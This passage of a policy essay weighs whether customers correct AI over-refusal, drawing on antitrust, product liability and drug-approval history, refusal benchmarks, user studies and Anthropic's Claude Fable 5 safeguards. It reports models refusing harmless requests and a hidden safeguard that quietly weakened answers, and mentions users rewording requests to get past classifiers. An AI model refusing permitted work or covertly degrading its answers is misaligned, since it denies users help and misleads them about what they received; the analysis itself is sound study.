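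An open refusal is only loosely comparable to these cases, because it deceives nobody and most of the firms that lost their reputations had deceived someone. A mis-sold mortgage product is more like an answer that a developer has weakened without telling the user. The studies suggest that exposing this practice could be expensive for the developer.

It would also be difficult to repeat these studies on AI companies. Privately held developers have no daily share price, and a chatbot may barely affect the share price of a listed company that sells many products. If the chatbot accounts for 5% of the company's value and an error destroys a tenth of that, the company loses 0.5%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary price movements. Armour and colleagues found that larger firms lost proportionally less, although the result disappeared in some of their checks. Customers can still leave either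 kind of company, and a cancelled subscription costs both the same revenue. Cancellations and contract renewals would be better evidence than share prices for both.

In a column for VoxEU, an economics policy site, Armour, Mayer and Polo concluded that regulators should impose much greater penalties for wrongs against third parties, since the market penalizes them so little. Their argument is about fines and applies only partly to testing. Regulators cannot fine a developer for harmful compliance that nobody has found, so they have to look for it. But in the third-party cases the regulator publicly named each firm and described what it had done, and investors showed no sign of expecting customers to leave. Publishing a bad test result on harmful compliance may get just as little response on its own, so a regulator would probably need a further power, such as fining the developer or delaying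 a release.

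## The same argument in antitrust, product liability and drug approval

The idea that public bodies should leave self-correcting errors alone is older than AI. Lawyers and economists have made the argument about monopolies and dangerous products, and US drug law came close to applying it from 1938 to 1962. The government checked whether new medicines were safe, but mostly left doctors and patients to find out whether they worked. Officials later reviewed those medicines, so there is evidence of how well doctors and patients judged them.

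### Monopolies and court rulings

Antitrust law forbids practices that harm competition, such as agreements between rivals to fix prices. A court can make a false positive by condemning a practice that did no harm, or a false negative by permitting one that did. Easterbrook (1985) argued in *The Limits of Antitrust*, first published in 1984, that false negatives matter less because competition corrects them. When a firm gets away with a monopoly, its high prices attract competitors, who bring the prices down. Competition doesn't correct a false positive in this way, because a ruling that bans a useful practice binds later cases, and other firms have to give up the practice too.

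In antitrust the court makes these errors, whereas with AI the developer makes them and the regulator decides which to look for. But in both cases the argument is that a public body should worry less about errors the market will correct.

How much less depends on how long each error lasts. Let *p* be the chance that a practice is harmful, *m* the yearly cost of permitting a harmful one, and *T* the number of years before rivals end the harm. Let *b* be the yearly benefit lost when a court bans a useful practice, and *S* the number of years the ban lasts. Leaving aside legal costs and interest, permitting the practice is the better policy if

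*p* × *m* × *T* < (1 − *p*) × *b* × *S*.

Suppose a practice is as likely to be harmful as useful, a mistaken ban does as much harm per year as a monopoly, rivals end a monopoly in two years, and a mistaken ban lasts twenty. Banning the practice then does ten times as much expected harm as permitting it. If a monopoly lasts eight years instead, the ratio falls to two and a half, and a court should ban the practice if a monopoly does more than two and a half times as much harm per year as a mistaken ban.

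Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, accepts this way of weighing errors but disputes the claim that monopolies fade quickly. General Motors, IBM, Kodak and Xerox generally kept their dominance for decades, though defenders of the claim cite them because they eventually lost it. Cartels can last too. Baker cites a study of 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They lasted more than eight years on average, and antitrust enforcement ended 80% of them, so many would probably have lasted longer without it.

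High prices don't always attract rivals either. A newcomer may stay out if it expects prices to fall once it enters the market, and a dominant firm can obstruct it. Microsoft protected Windows by excluding rival web browsers and the Java programming language, which could have made customers less dependent on Windows. The Lorain Journal, an Ohio newspaper, protected its monopoly by obstructing a radio station.

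Baker also rejects the idea that bad rulings outlast monopolies, but the record is mixed. From 1977 the US Supreme Court relaxed several antitrust rules that critics considered too strict, but its outright ban on manufacturers fixing the resale price of their goods lasted from 1911 to 2007.

Over-refusal could correct itself faster than a monopoly does, because a developer can retrain a classifier in weeks and a customer can try a rival the same day. But new competitors are a weak safeguard if only a few companies can afford to build a leading model and they all block the same requests. Easterbrook's main reason for restraint, that official errors persist, is weaker for AI testing than for court rulings, because a regulator should be able to replace a bad test before the next model comes out, while later courts inherit a bad precedent.

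### Lawsuits over dangerous products

Product liability law lets customers sue a manufacturer whose product has injured them. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that these lawsuits may cost more than they are worth when a product is widely sold. Manufacturers already face customers who avoid dangerous products and regulators who set safety standards, so the safety benefit of lawsuits is only what they add to those two pressures. Insurance already pays for many of the injuries, and legal expenses come to more than a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

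Customers can react strongly to reports that a product is dangerous. Tylenol's market share fell from 35% to 5% after seven people died in 1982 from contaminated capsules of the painkiller. Odwalla's juice sales fell by 90% in 1996 after bacteria in some of its products killed one person and made sixty others ill. Audi's US sales fell by 69% after reports that its cars accelerated on their own, although a later government study blamed the drivers. The Audi case shows that customers punish what they believe to be an error, even when the product is not at fault.

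All these dangers made national news. Polinsky and Shavell expect a much weaker response when a harm is small, rare, slow to appear, hard to trace or concealed. Their example is a lawnmower shield that stops the blades from throwing stones. Manufacturers have little reason to fit one if customers don't understand its purpose. A regulator or a court might not understand it either, because whatever keeps the information from customers may also keep it from officials.

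The statistical evidence comes from three industries where lawsuits multiplied. Makers of small aircraft spent $24 million on liability claims in 1976 and $210 million in 1986, but the fatal accident rate fell no faster than before. Makers of a vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus faced about two lawsuits a year from 1978 to 1980 and 217 a year from 1985 to 1987, and the vaccine did not become safer. In a study of motor vehicles, John Graham found no measurable effect of liability on deaths.

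Goldberg and Zipursky reply in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010) that this argument applies a stricter standard to lawsuits than to markets. A few collapses in sales count as proof that markets work, while lawsuits count as effective only if they have a measurable effect across a whole industry. Customers may also react only after much of the damage is done. Defective Firestone tyres probably caused several hundred deaths over several years before the company recalled them.

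Goldberg and Zipursky's reply is most convincing on the studies, which measured what happened when courts moved from ordinary negligence rules to stricter liability. None of them examined what manufacturers would do if injured customers could not sue at all. Goldberg and Zipursky also doubt that markets and lawsuits work separately, since a lawsuit can uncover a danger that newspapers then report, and the reports can drive customers away. Even if markets and lawsuits did duplicate each other, that alone would not show which one to remove.

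Both sides draw on Graham's work, which included case studies of five safety problems, including the Ford Pinto's fuel tank. Graham concluded that other pressures would eventually have produced every improvement without lawsuits, but that lawsuits contributed to most of them and sometimes sped them up.

The same caution applies to evidence that customers correct over-refusal. Developers have reduced over-refusal while researchers such as Cui and colleagues published refusal rates and journalists reported on the most restrictive models, so the improvement can't show what customers would achieve if nobody measured it. However, the principle would stop only regulators from testing for over-refusal, and other testers could continue.

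Polinsky and Shavell limit their argument to injured customers. Like Trout, they expect a firm to lose little business when it injures other people, so they conclude that the case for liability is stronger there. Exxon's revenue, for example, rose from $22.2 billion in the quarter of the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill to $23.6 billion in the next, although revenue also depends on the price of oil.

They also expect markets to work better for widely sold products, because journalists and regulators notice problems with them. Their example of a danger that the market tends to miss is a faulty space heater from a small local manufacturer. Leading AI models get plenty of attention, but each one answers such a wide range of requests that an error affecting only a few genomics researchers may attract no more notice than the faulty heater.

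### Drug approval before and after 1962

Drug approval is a more direct test of leaving an error to buyers. In 1937 an untested medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100 Americans. *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, a history by the US Food and Drug Administration, describes the law that Congress passed the next year. The law required a company to give the agency evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. The company's application took effect after 60 days unless the agency intervened.

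The law did not generally require evidence that a drug worked. The agency sometimes asked for it anyway, for example when a manufacturer claimed that its drug treated a deadly disease that already had an effective treatment. It reasoned that an ineffective drug is unsafe if a patient takes it instead of one that works. Officials therefore could not completely separate the error they tested for, an unsafe drug, from the error they left to buyers, an ineffective one.

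In 1960 an American company applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on the market in other countries. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, refused to approve it because the company had provided too little clinical evidence, particularly about long-term toxicity. By late 1961, foreign health officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which eventually affected thousands of children. By then the company had distributed thalidomide to nearly 20,000 American patients without the FDA's knowledge, and the FDA identified 17 cases of birth defects in the United States.

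In October 1962, Congress passed the Drug Amendments, which required companies to provide substantial evidence, from well-controlled studies by qualified experts, that a drug was effective as well as safe. The FDA had to explicitly approve each drug, and companies had to promptly report harmful side effects. Thalidomide was unsafe, and Frances Kelsey of the FDA had already blocked it under the existing law. The effectiveness requirement addressed a different error, the sale of drugs that didn't work, which the law had mostly left to doctors and patients.

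The distinction between safety and effectiveness in drugs differs from the one between harmful compliance and over-refusal in AI. Unsafe drugs and useless drugs both hurt the people who take them, whereas harmful compliance mostly hurts people other than the user. The period before 1962 therefore provides evidence about only one of the principle's premises, that buyers will correct an error when it hurts them.

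### What the review of older drugs found

The 1962 law also required the agency to reconsider the drugs it had approved for safety alone since 1938, about 4,000 of which were still on sale. In 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of six experts each. *Cardiovascular Drugs*, an editorial on the review, reports that two of the panels covered about 300 heart and circulation products. By 1969 the panels had examined about 3,400 formulations and 16,000 claimed uses.

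Only 12% of the drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed. The panels rated 40% of the claimed uses as less than effective, a category that included uses with some supporting evidence. The agency then gathered more data, held hearings and fought companies in court. By 1984 it had completed nearly all the cases and classed about a third of the drugs as ineffective.

These figures probably overstate how many drugs were useless. The panels relied on evidence from the companies, which generally had no legal duty to collect it before 1962. The agency's final category covers any drug without substantial evidence of effectiveness, so some drugs that worked could have failed. The figures also count widely used and rarely used drugs equally, so they don't show how often patients took a drug that did nothing.

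However, doctors had not abandoned all the bad drugs. Mintz (1969) reported in *Science* that Panalba, an antibiotic combination that the review's expert panel judged hazardous, was one of Upjohn's most popular products, so many doctors were evidently prescribing it. Upjohn sued when the agency moved to take it off the market.

The review is still unfinished. The FDA's web page *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a final decision on a group of hormone tablets dated May 2026, more than 63 years after the law passed. A few other cases remain open, including one on extended-release nitroglycerin, and the agency lets companies keep selling the drugs in the meantime. Once a product has been on sale for years, its maker has revenue to protect and the money to fight regulation. A regulator that leaves an error to the market may find it harder to act later if the market fails to correct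 it.

### Why doctors and patients can miss a useless drug

If an anaesthetic doesn't work, the surgeon and the patient find out immediately. But many illnesses improve without treatment, so a patient who recovers after taking an ineffective pill may credit the pill.

Suppose 70% of patients with an infection recover within a week on their own, and an effective drug raises this to 80%. A doctor who treats 20 patients can expect 14 recoveries with a useless drug and 16 with the effective one. A difference of two patients could easily be due to chance, since the doctor would see 16 or more recoveries nearly a quarter of the time with the useless drug.

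A controlled trial solves this by giving the drug to one group and a dummy pill to a similar group, then comparing the results. In this example, each group would need about 300 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Few doctors see that many patients with one condition, and fewer still could withhold treatment from half of them. The effectiveness of drugs like this is therefore a credence quality, because neither expertise nor repeated use is enough to judge it.

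An outright refusal by an AI model is closer to the failed anaesthetic, because users can see the failure. Users need a comparison to detect a quietly weakened answer, just as doctors do to detect the useless pill. The drug record therefore supports leaving visible refusals to customers, but not every error that harms them.

### What the 1962 law cost

The economist Sam Peltzman published an influential estimate of the law's costs in 1973. He counted the new drugs that companies introduced each year, separating those based on a new chemical compound from new versions and combinations of existing drugs.

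| Average per year | 1951–54 | 1955–58 | 1959–62 | 1963–66 | 1967–70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical compounds | 39 | 42 | 44 | 17 | 15 |
| Other new drugs | 303 | 352 | 239 | 120 | 69 |

Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a profile of Peltzman in a libertarian magazine, summarises the conclusions. The law and its enforcement had halved the number of new drugs and doubled the cost of developing one. Weaker competition between drugs cost consumers another $50 million a year. The law imposed a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented. The proportion of ineffective drugs had not fallen.

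If this is right, buyers had been screening out useless drugs reasonably well, and the government made patients worse off by doing the job for them. The decline might have had another cause. The count of other new drugs was already falling before 1962, and companies might have become more careful after thalidomide whatever Congress did. But a gradual shortage of research ideas doesn't easily explain why the number of new compounds was stable for twelve years and then dropped by more than 60%. Grabowski and Vernon's *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* also identifies regulation as a major reason why developing drugs became more expensive and risky.

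A more serious objection is that Peltzman inferred effectiveness largely from demand. He reasoned that if doctors had been prescribing many useless drugs before 1962, they would have learned this from experience and prescribed them less, so sales would have weakened. He found little sign of this. But if doctors could not tell that a drug was useless, its sales would have held up and the method would have counted it as effective. Reason expected the agency's defenders to dispute whether consumers' choices were a good guide to effectiveness, and the official review gave them grounds to do so.

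But the review does not refute Peltzman's estimate of what patients lost. Even if a third of the older drugs were ineffective, the law could still have done more harm than good by delaying drugs that were valuable enough. *Peltzman Revisited*, a working paper that uses recent data, finds that the fast approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. It also notes that patients waiting for a drug's approval may turn to treatments outside the agency's control, which can be unsafe or ineffective. Similarly, AI users who are refused may switch to a model with weaker safeguards, in which case the refusal would not protect anyone.

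Drug regulation also changed who could compete. Grabowski and Vernon found that innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies. If AI testing became expensive enough to drive out smaller developers, customers would have fewer alternatives when a model refused their requests, so the market would do less to correct over-refusal. Under the principle, a regulator therefore has to keep its tests cheap for developers.

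### Blame for approving and blame for delaying

Officials who approve drugs can approve a harmful drug or delay a good one, and they are likely to suffer more for the first mistake. When an approved drug injures people, the victims can be identified, and reporters can find out who signed the approval. If the agency delays a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had. Their families may never learn that a treatment existed, and nobody can say for certain which patients it would have saved.

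The reaction to thalidomide fits this pattern. A newspaper headline called Kelsey a "heroine" for keeping a bad drug off the market. According to the FDA's history, public expectations of the agency rose after 1962, and later safety problems could bring a quick and dramatic reaction. Complaints about delay were debated for two decades.

Unequal blame can change decisions a great deal. Suppose a drug has a chance *q* of being harmful. It will do harm *H* if it is, and good *B* if it isn't. Approving it does more good than harm on average if

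(1 − *q*) × *B* > *q* × *H*.

An official who counts harm from an approved drug *k* times as heavily as benefits lost through delay will approve it only if

(1 − *q*) × *B* > *k* × *q* × *H*.

If *B* and *H* are equal, patients gain on average from any drug with less than a 50% chance of being harmful. An official with a *k* of 9 would reject every drug with more than a 10% chance. These numbers are invented, and the history of thalidomide doesn't show how large *k* is in practice. *k* is probably smaller when people can see how delay harms them, as they could while waiting for a vaccine in 2020.

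In 1992, Congress partly remedied the problem of slow drug approvals. Drug companies began paying fees to fund the FDA's reviews, and the agency committed to target times for completing them. The FDA says the argument over slow approvals then faded. The targets let outsiders measure delays and hold the agency responsible for them.

An AI regulator would face similar incentives. People would ask why its test had missed the danger if a terrorist used a model that had passed, but few would blame the regulator if a biologist lost a month to refusals. A regulator that followed the principle would also have no figures of its own on over-refusal, which would make it harder for its staff to argue that a safeguard had become too strict. Refusal rates from an independent tester could serve the same purpose as the review targets did for drugs.

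AI customers have one advantage over patients in correcting this bias. A patient usually can't buy an unapproved drug and may not know it exists, while a user whose request is refused knows immediately and can often try another model. This helps the user much more than it helps anyone who would have benefited from the user's work.

Testing an AI model's usefulness is also much cheaper than testing a drug's. Trials on patients can take years, and they were a large part of the expense that Peltzman attributed to the 1962 law. If the developer cooperates, a tester can find out whether a safeguard weakens a model's answers by asking the same harmless questions with and without the safeguard and having experts grade the answers blind. No patient has to wait for the result, and the tester can repeat the comparison whenever the developer changes the safeguard. The cost of proving that a drug works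 was the best argument for leaving that judgment to doctors, but it is a much weaker argument for leaving hidden AI errors to customers.

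## How far customers have corrected over-refusal

Most developers' models refused far fewer harmless requests in 2024 than in 2023, as the principle predicts if customers punish over-refusal. It is harder to show that customers caused the drop, because developers were also learning to build better safeguards and had other motives for fixing the error.

### Refusal rates across model generations

Cui and colleagues cite a 2023 complaint that Claude 2.1 refused to kill a Python process, which only means stopping a running program. In 2024 Anthropic replaced the Claude 2 models with Claude 3, and Meta replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3. Both companies reported that the new models refused fewer harmless requests.

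Cui and colleagues compared these claims with results from OR-Bench. To build it, they had an AI model write 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, such as violence and privacy, and then rewrite each one as five harmless requests that still sounded dangerous. For example, a request about how to kill someone could become a request to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models voted on whether each new request was harmless. This produced 80,000 requests, and the researchers' error rates imply that fewer than 2% of them were harmful.

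The table shows what share of the roughly 1,000 hardest requests each model refused. The researchers chose these requests because leading models had refused them.

| Model line | Oldest tested | Next | Newest tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2.1: 99.8% | 3 Opus: 91.0% | 3.5 Sonnet: 43.8% |
| Llama, 70 billion parameters | 2: 96.0% | 3: 37.7% | 3.1: 3.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023: 57.4% | June 2023: 38.4% | January 2024: 12.7% |
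| Gemini Pro | 1.0: 9.7% | – | 1.5: 88.0% |

The results support Meta's claim about Llama 3. Claude 3 improved much less, and the big improvement came with Claude 3.5. Anthropic later confirmed in its report on Claude 3.5 that Claude 3 had refused a lot of harmless requests.

The table probably exaggerates some of these changes. The researchers used some models' refusals to help choose the hard requests, so those models will look worse than models that came out later. This could explain part of the drop from Claude 3 to Claude 3.5 and part of the rise from Gemini 1.0 to 1.5. Claude 2.1 refused nearly all of the hard requests but 73% of the full set of 80,000.

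Some of the improvement also reduced safety. The January 2024 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo refused only 62% of the benchmark's harmful requests, and Cui and colleagues concluded that OpenAI seemed to have reduced over-refusal by letting the model answer more harmful requests. OpenAI's GPT-4 models refused about as few harmless requests as that version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but many more harmful ones.

Google went in the opposite direction. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused nine times as many of the harmless requests as Gemini 1.0 Pro, and it was also significantly safer. Google may have thought the extra safety was worth annoying some customers, or it may have had few customers who sent requests like these. Either way, the prospect of losing customers did not stop it from releasing a model that refused more.

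### How users react to a refusal

Chatbot Arena is a website where users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used these votes to measure how much users dislike refusals. Pasch first sorted 3,500 answers by hand, separating refusals for ethical reasons, such as safety or legality, from refusals for technical reasons, such as having no access to the current gold price. Answers that included a disclaimer but still attempted the task had their own categories. Pasch then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to 49,938 comparisons. The classifier was right 88% of the time when tested on answers it had not seen.

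Ordinary answers won 36% of their comparisons, lost 33% and tied the rest. Ethical refusals won only 8%, and 4% when the other model gave an ordinary answer. Technical refusals won 16%. After controlling for the models involved and features such as answer length, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal reduced the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, compared with 21 for a technical one.

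Users also punished refusals that were probably justified. Of the requests that models refused on ethical grounds, an OpenAI moderation tool flagged 30% as sensitive, for example because they involved illegal activity. Refusals of these requests won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the rest, but they still lost about four times as often as they won. A developer that wanted more votes would therefore have a reason to cut justified refusals too.

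Voting on Chatbot Arena takes almost no effort, and the site shows the refusal right next to another model's answer. People who use a single chatbot don't see how another model would have answered, and switching takes some effort. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, looked instead at what people did after a refusal in ordinary conversations.

Comparing users who got a refusal with users who got an answer would be misleading, because people who send risky requests tend to leave sooner whatever the model does. Kireyev addressed this problem by using the randomness in chatbots' answers. The same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer an identical request in another. For example, Vicuna-13b received the same request for a violent gangster speech in two conversations. The user left the conversation in which it refused and continued the one in which it complied. Kireyev combined comparisons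 like this with a statistical adjustment for the content of each request.

The study had enough data for precise estimates on 13 combinations of model and dataset. In seven, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The adjustment greatly changed the results for some models, including Koala-13b, where it shrank the difference from 21 points to a statistically insignificant 3.

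The size of the effect also depended on who used the model. A refusal by GPT-4o caused a drop of 7.6 points among general users of one service, but only 2.9 points in a sample Kireyev weighted towards risky requests. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo data, 78% of the messages users wrote after a refusal repeated or escalated the request.

These results show that many users notice and dislike refusals, but not how many paying customers leave. Someone who abandons a conversation may start another the next day. Kireyev also studied only requests with some sign of risk, so many of the refusals may have been correct. The users in that study were disproportionately enthusiasts and testers.

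*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) comes closer to measuring competition. It uses votes from LMArena, a later name for Chatbot Arena, to estimate how refusals affect which model people choose. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger market shares, but they also refused more, which allowed weaker open-source models to compete for users with risky requests. Customers who want fewer refusals can therefore switch models, though they may have to accept a worse one. The market shares were inferred from votes, so the study does not show how much money the proprietary developers lost.

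Developers can also make refusals less annoying without refusing less often. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to judge different responses to potentially harmful requests. Giving general information without usable details reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. A biologist who gets such an answer may be less likely to cancel her subscription, even though she still can't plan her experiment.

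Users may prefer a worse error to a refusal. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports an experiment in which people were less satisfied when an AI declined to answer than when it made something up. Explaining an occasional refusal raised average satisfaction with it from 1.23 to 1.91, but people who never received a refusal were still slightly more satisfied overall. If people react to safety refusals the same way, a developer could please its customers by replacing refusals with plausible but unreliable answers.

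### How Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5 is a detailed recent example of a developer reducing over-refusal. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). Blocked requests, including most requests about biology or chemistry, went to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said at the time that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and it would reduce false positives as quickly as it could.

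An average like this can hide a serious problem for a small group. If 3% of sessions were about biology and every one of them fell back, the average could stay below 5% even though biologists could hardly use the model. The figure also combines harmless requests with harmful ones that the classifiers were right to block.

Customers complained almost immediately about Claude Fable 5's refusals to answer harmless questions, as Claburn (2026) reported on 10 June in *It blocked us at 'hello'*. A US export order took the model offline later that month, and Anthropic relaunched it on 1 July with a new cyber classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier flagged more harmless coding requests. More complaints followed, and *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* reported that the filters were blocking many software development tasks.

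On 7 August Anthropic announced the update that cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Before retraining the classifier, it spent several weeks revising its rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. Anthropic expected Fable 5 to answer many more questions about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework, and to give doctors more help with clinical tasks.

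The update helped professional biologists much less. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to another model, which by then was the newer Opus 5. Anthropic said that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

An 85% reduction in fallbacks could still mean no improvement for these researchers. As an invented example, suppose the old classifier blocked 1,000 biology requests a day, of which 850 were everyday health and education questions and 150 came from researchers. If the new classifier allowed all the everyday questions but still blocked all the researchers' requests, fallbacks would drop by 85%. A regulator would therefore need separate figures for each group of users before concluding that the market had corrected the error.

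Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September. MacRumors (2026) reported that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer cybersecurity false positives. However, Anthropic says in the model's documentation that it widened the cyber safety margin because Fable 5.1 was better at hacking. It also defines false positives as requests that the classifier is not intended to block, which leaves out harmless requests that Anthropic blocks on purpose. If the 60% figure uses the same definition, the total number of harmless requests blocked may have fallen by less than 60%. Fable 5.1's safeguards produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

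The next version, Fable 5.2, came out on 9 November. It cost 20% less and kept strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) directed organisations doing biomedical or security research to recently expanded trusted access programmes, through which they can apply for Mythos, the same model with looser safeguards. Professional researchers whom Anthropic approves can therefore get around the over-refusals, but the rest still face the standard safeguards.

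### Products that may have become stricter

Google may be a counterexample. *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that an update to the Gemini app in late August 2026 tightened its safety filters without announcement. Users complained that the app blocked fiction that mentioned blood and a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The app's rating in Google's Play Store reportedly fell from 4.66 to 3.86 stars.

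The evidence for this is weak. The AI Downside is a blog devoted to criticising AI. It relies mostly on users' posts and gives two different dates for one of its main sources. Even if the account is accurate, the stricter filters would count against the principle only if Google kept them despite losing customers. Customers correct an error only after they encounter it, so a drop in ratings could be the start of that correction.

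Developers may also correct over-refusal for some customers before others. Feldmann and Gosain (2026) tested sensitive statements on the Gemini and ChatGPT web apps and on the programming interfaces that other companies use to build products. The web apps consistently moderated more. Businesses may get fewer refusals because they spend more or are more willing to switch. But Google and OpenAI may also be more careful with an app that anyone can open, including children, and expect businesses to add their own filters.

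### Other explanations for the improvement

The timing of the changes to Fable fits a commercial explanation. Customers complained in June and July, and Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August and improved its cyber safeguards in September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) interpreted the September release as a sign that developers now need to address customers' concerns as well as build more intelligent models.

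But on the day it launched Fable 5, before the public had used it, Anthropic had already promised to narrow the safeguards. It might have made the same changes on the same schedule without any complaints. It may also have made the promise because it expected complaints, in which case customers influenced the decision before they complained.

Cheaper technology could also explain the improvement, and it can work together with pressure from customers. Suppose a developer cares only about profit over the next year. Over-refusal costs it $200,000 a year in lost profit, and the fix costs $500,000, so it leaves the error alone. If new methods reduce the cost of the fix to $100,000 the next year, the developer makes the change, even though its customers are no angrier than before. The cheaper fix explains the timing, but the developer would not have paid for it without the threat of losing customers.

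Customers can also make over-refusal easier to fix. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and says the reports help the company narrow its safeguards. Anthropic also said that the prompts and answers it retains would help it identify false positives. Both are useful whether or not any customer would have left. If they were the main cause of the improvement, customers' examples contributed more to it than the risk of losing their business did.

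Some employees may want to reduce over-refusal for its own sake. Anthropic says AI's greatest opportunity to improve the world is in biology and medicine, and staff who believe this have a reason to help biologists even if biologists bring in little revenue. Regulators should be wary of relying on this motive, because another developer's staff may not share it.

Over-refusal may also cost AI companies less than the complaints suggest. A customer whose request falls back to a weaker model still gets an answer, and customers who pay by usage are charged the weaker model's price. As of September 2026, Anthropic also charged for requests that its biology classifier blocked before the model wrote anything, a policy it said was meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. A wrongly blocked biology request can therefore bring in revenue, unless it annoys the customer enough to spend less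 later.

### How to find out whether lost revenue was the cause

Spending records would be much better evidence than complaints or votes. The August biology update reached Anthropic's own apps and platform first, and was due to reach the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft later. Suppose spending by biology customers rose by 8% on Anthropic's platform after the update, while spending by similar customers on the other services rose by 3%. The five-point difference would be an estimate of how much the fix increased revenue, as long as spending in the two groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate. The delay between the releases would also need to be long enough for customers to change their habits.

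A developer could also compare customers whose requests scored just above the refusal threshold with customers whose requests scored just below it. The classifier would have blocked only the first group, although the two groups' requests were almost equally suspicious. If the blocked customers cancelled more often over the next few months, the refusals were probably responsible. This comparison would suit safety classifiers better than Kireyev's method, which needs a model that sometimes refuses and sometimes answers the same request. Llama-2-13b refused risky requests so predictably that Kireyev could not get a precise estimate for it.

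Both comparisons would show how much revenue a developer loses through over-refusal, but not whether the loss persuaded it to act. To find that out, a regulator would need evidence of how the developer made its decision, such as forecasts of cancellations or the reasons managers gave for moving staff to the problem. The order in which a developer fixes its refusals could also help. Revenue is probably the main reason if it starts with those that lose it the most money, even when they are difficult to fix, while falling costs may explain more if it starts with the easiest. The August update fits both explanations, because everyday health questions probably come from many paying customers and are easier to distinguish from dangerous requests than professional research is.

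## Over-refusals that customers do not correct

Customers have little influence over refusals that they can't see, that mostly hurt other people, or that only a few of them ever meet.

### The hidden safeguard in Fable 5

The safeguard that Anthropic at first hid in Fable 5 applied to requests for help building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips or the infrastructure for training a model across many machines. It altered the user's prompt or adjusted the model's internal processing so that Fable 5 gave a less useful answer, whereas Fable 5's other safeguards passed requests to an older model with a notice. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes Anthropic's estimate that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

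Anthropic thought some of these requests could be harmful. Its terms forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models, and it worried about speeding up developers whose safeguards were weaker than its own. But a classifier that detects work on training infrastructure can also flag a researcher who has no plans to compete.

Even a tester could easily have missed the safeguard. If 0.03% of traffic means three in every 10,000 requests, someone who sent 1,000 typical requests had about a 26% chance of triggering it at least once.

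A critic, Jonathon Ready, drew attention to the paragraph about the safeguard in the 319-page system card, the safety document that Anthropic published with the model. A backlash began within hours, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026). The next day Anthropic apologised and said it would make the safeguard visible.

Customers could hardly have left in large numbers within a day, and most of those affected didn't know they were. Goldman quotes critics including an open-model researcher, a former White House adviser and a former Anthropic employee, but in the quotations none of them describes receiving a weakened answer. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that the US export order took the model offline from 12 June, so sales figures from the following weeks would not show whether customers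 left over the safeguard.

Publicity therefore led to the correction, though it may have worked because Anthropic feared losing customers. When a developer secretly weakens one kind of answer, every customer has a reason to doubt the others. Anthropic also had to consider investors, since it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing just over a week before the release.

The correction depended on Anthropic's own disclosure, and a developer that expects a similar reaction has a reason to disclose less. A regulator could require developers to report any safeguard that weakens answers without notice. This would take much less work than searching for hidden safeguards, but the regulator would still need a way to check the reports.

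Users sometimes notice a hidden change on their own. Goldman mentions that developers complained earlier in 2026 that changes Anthropic had quietly made to Claude Code had degraded it. Programmers use a coding tool all day and can run the code it writes, so they are more likely to notice a general decline than a few researchers are to notice a decline in answers on one subject.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. People can probe a visible safeguard, for example by rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard gives them much less feedback, so Anthropic could aim it narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner.

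A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined the visible version. Anthropic says in the revised *System Card* (2026) that it prioritized the robustness and coverage of its classifiers so that it could launch sooner, and would work on their precision later. The backlash may therefore have led Fable 5 to block more harmless requests. Researchers probably still gained from the change, because they can try another model when they see a refusal but may build on an answer that was quietly weakened.

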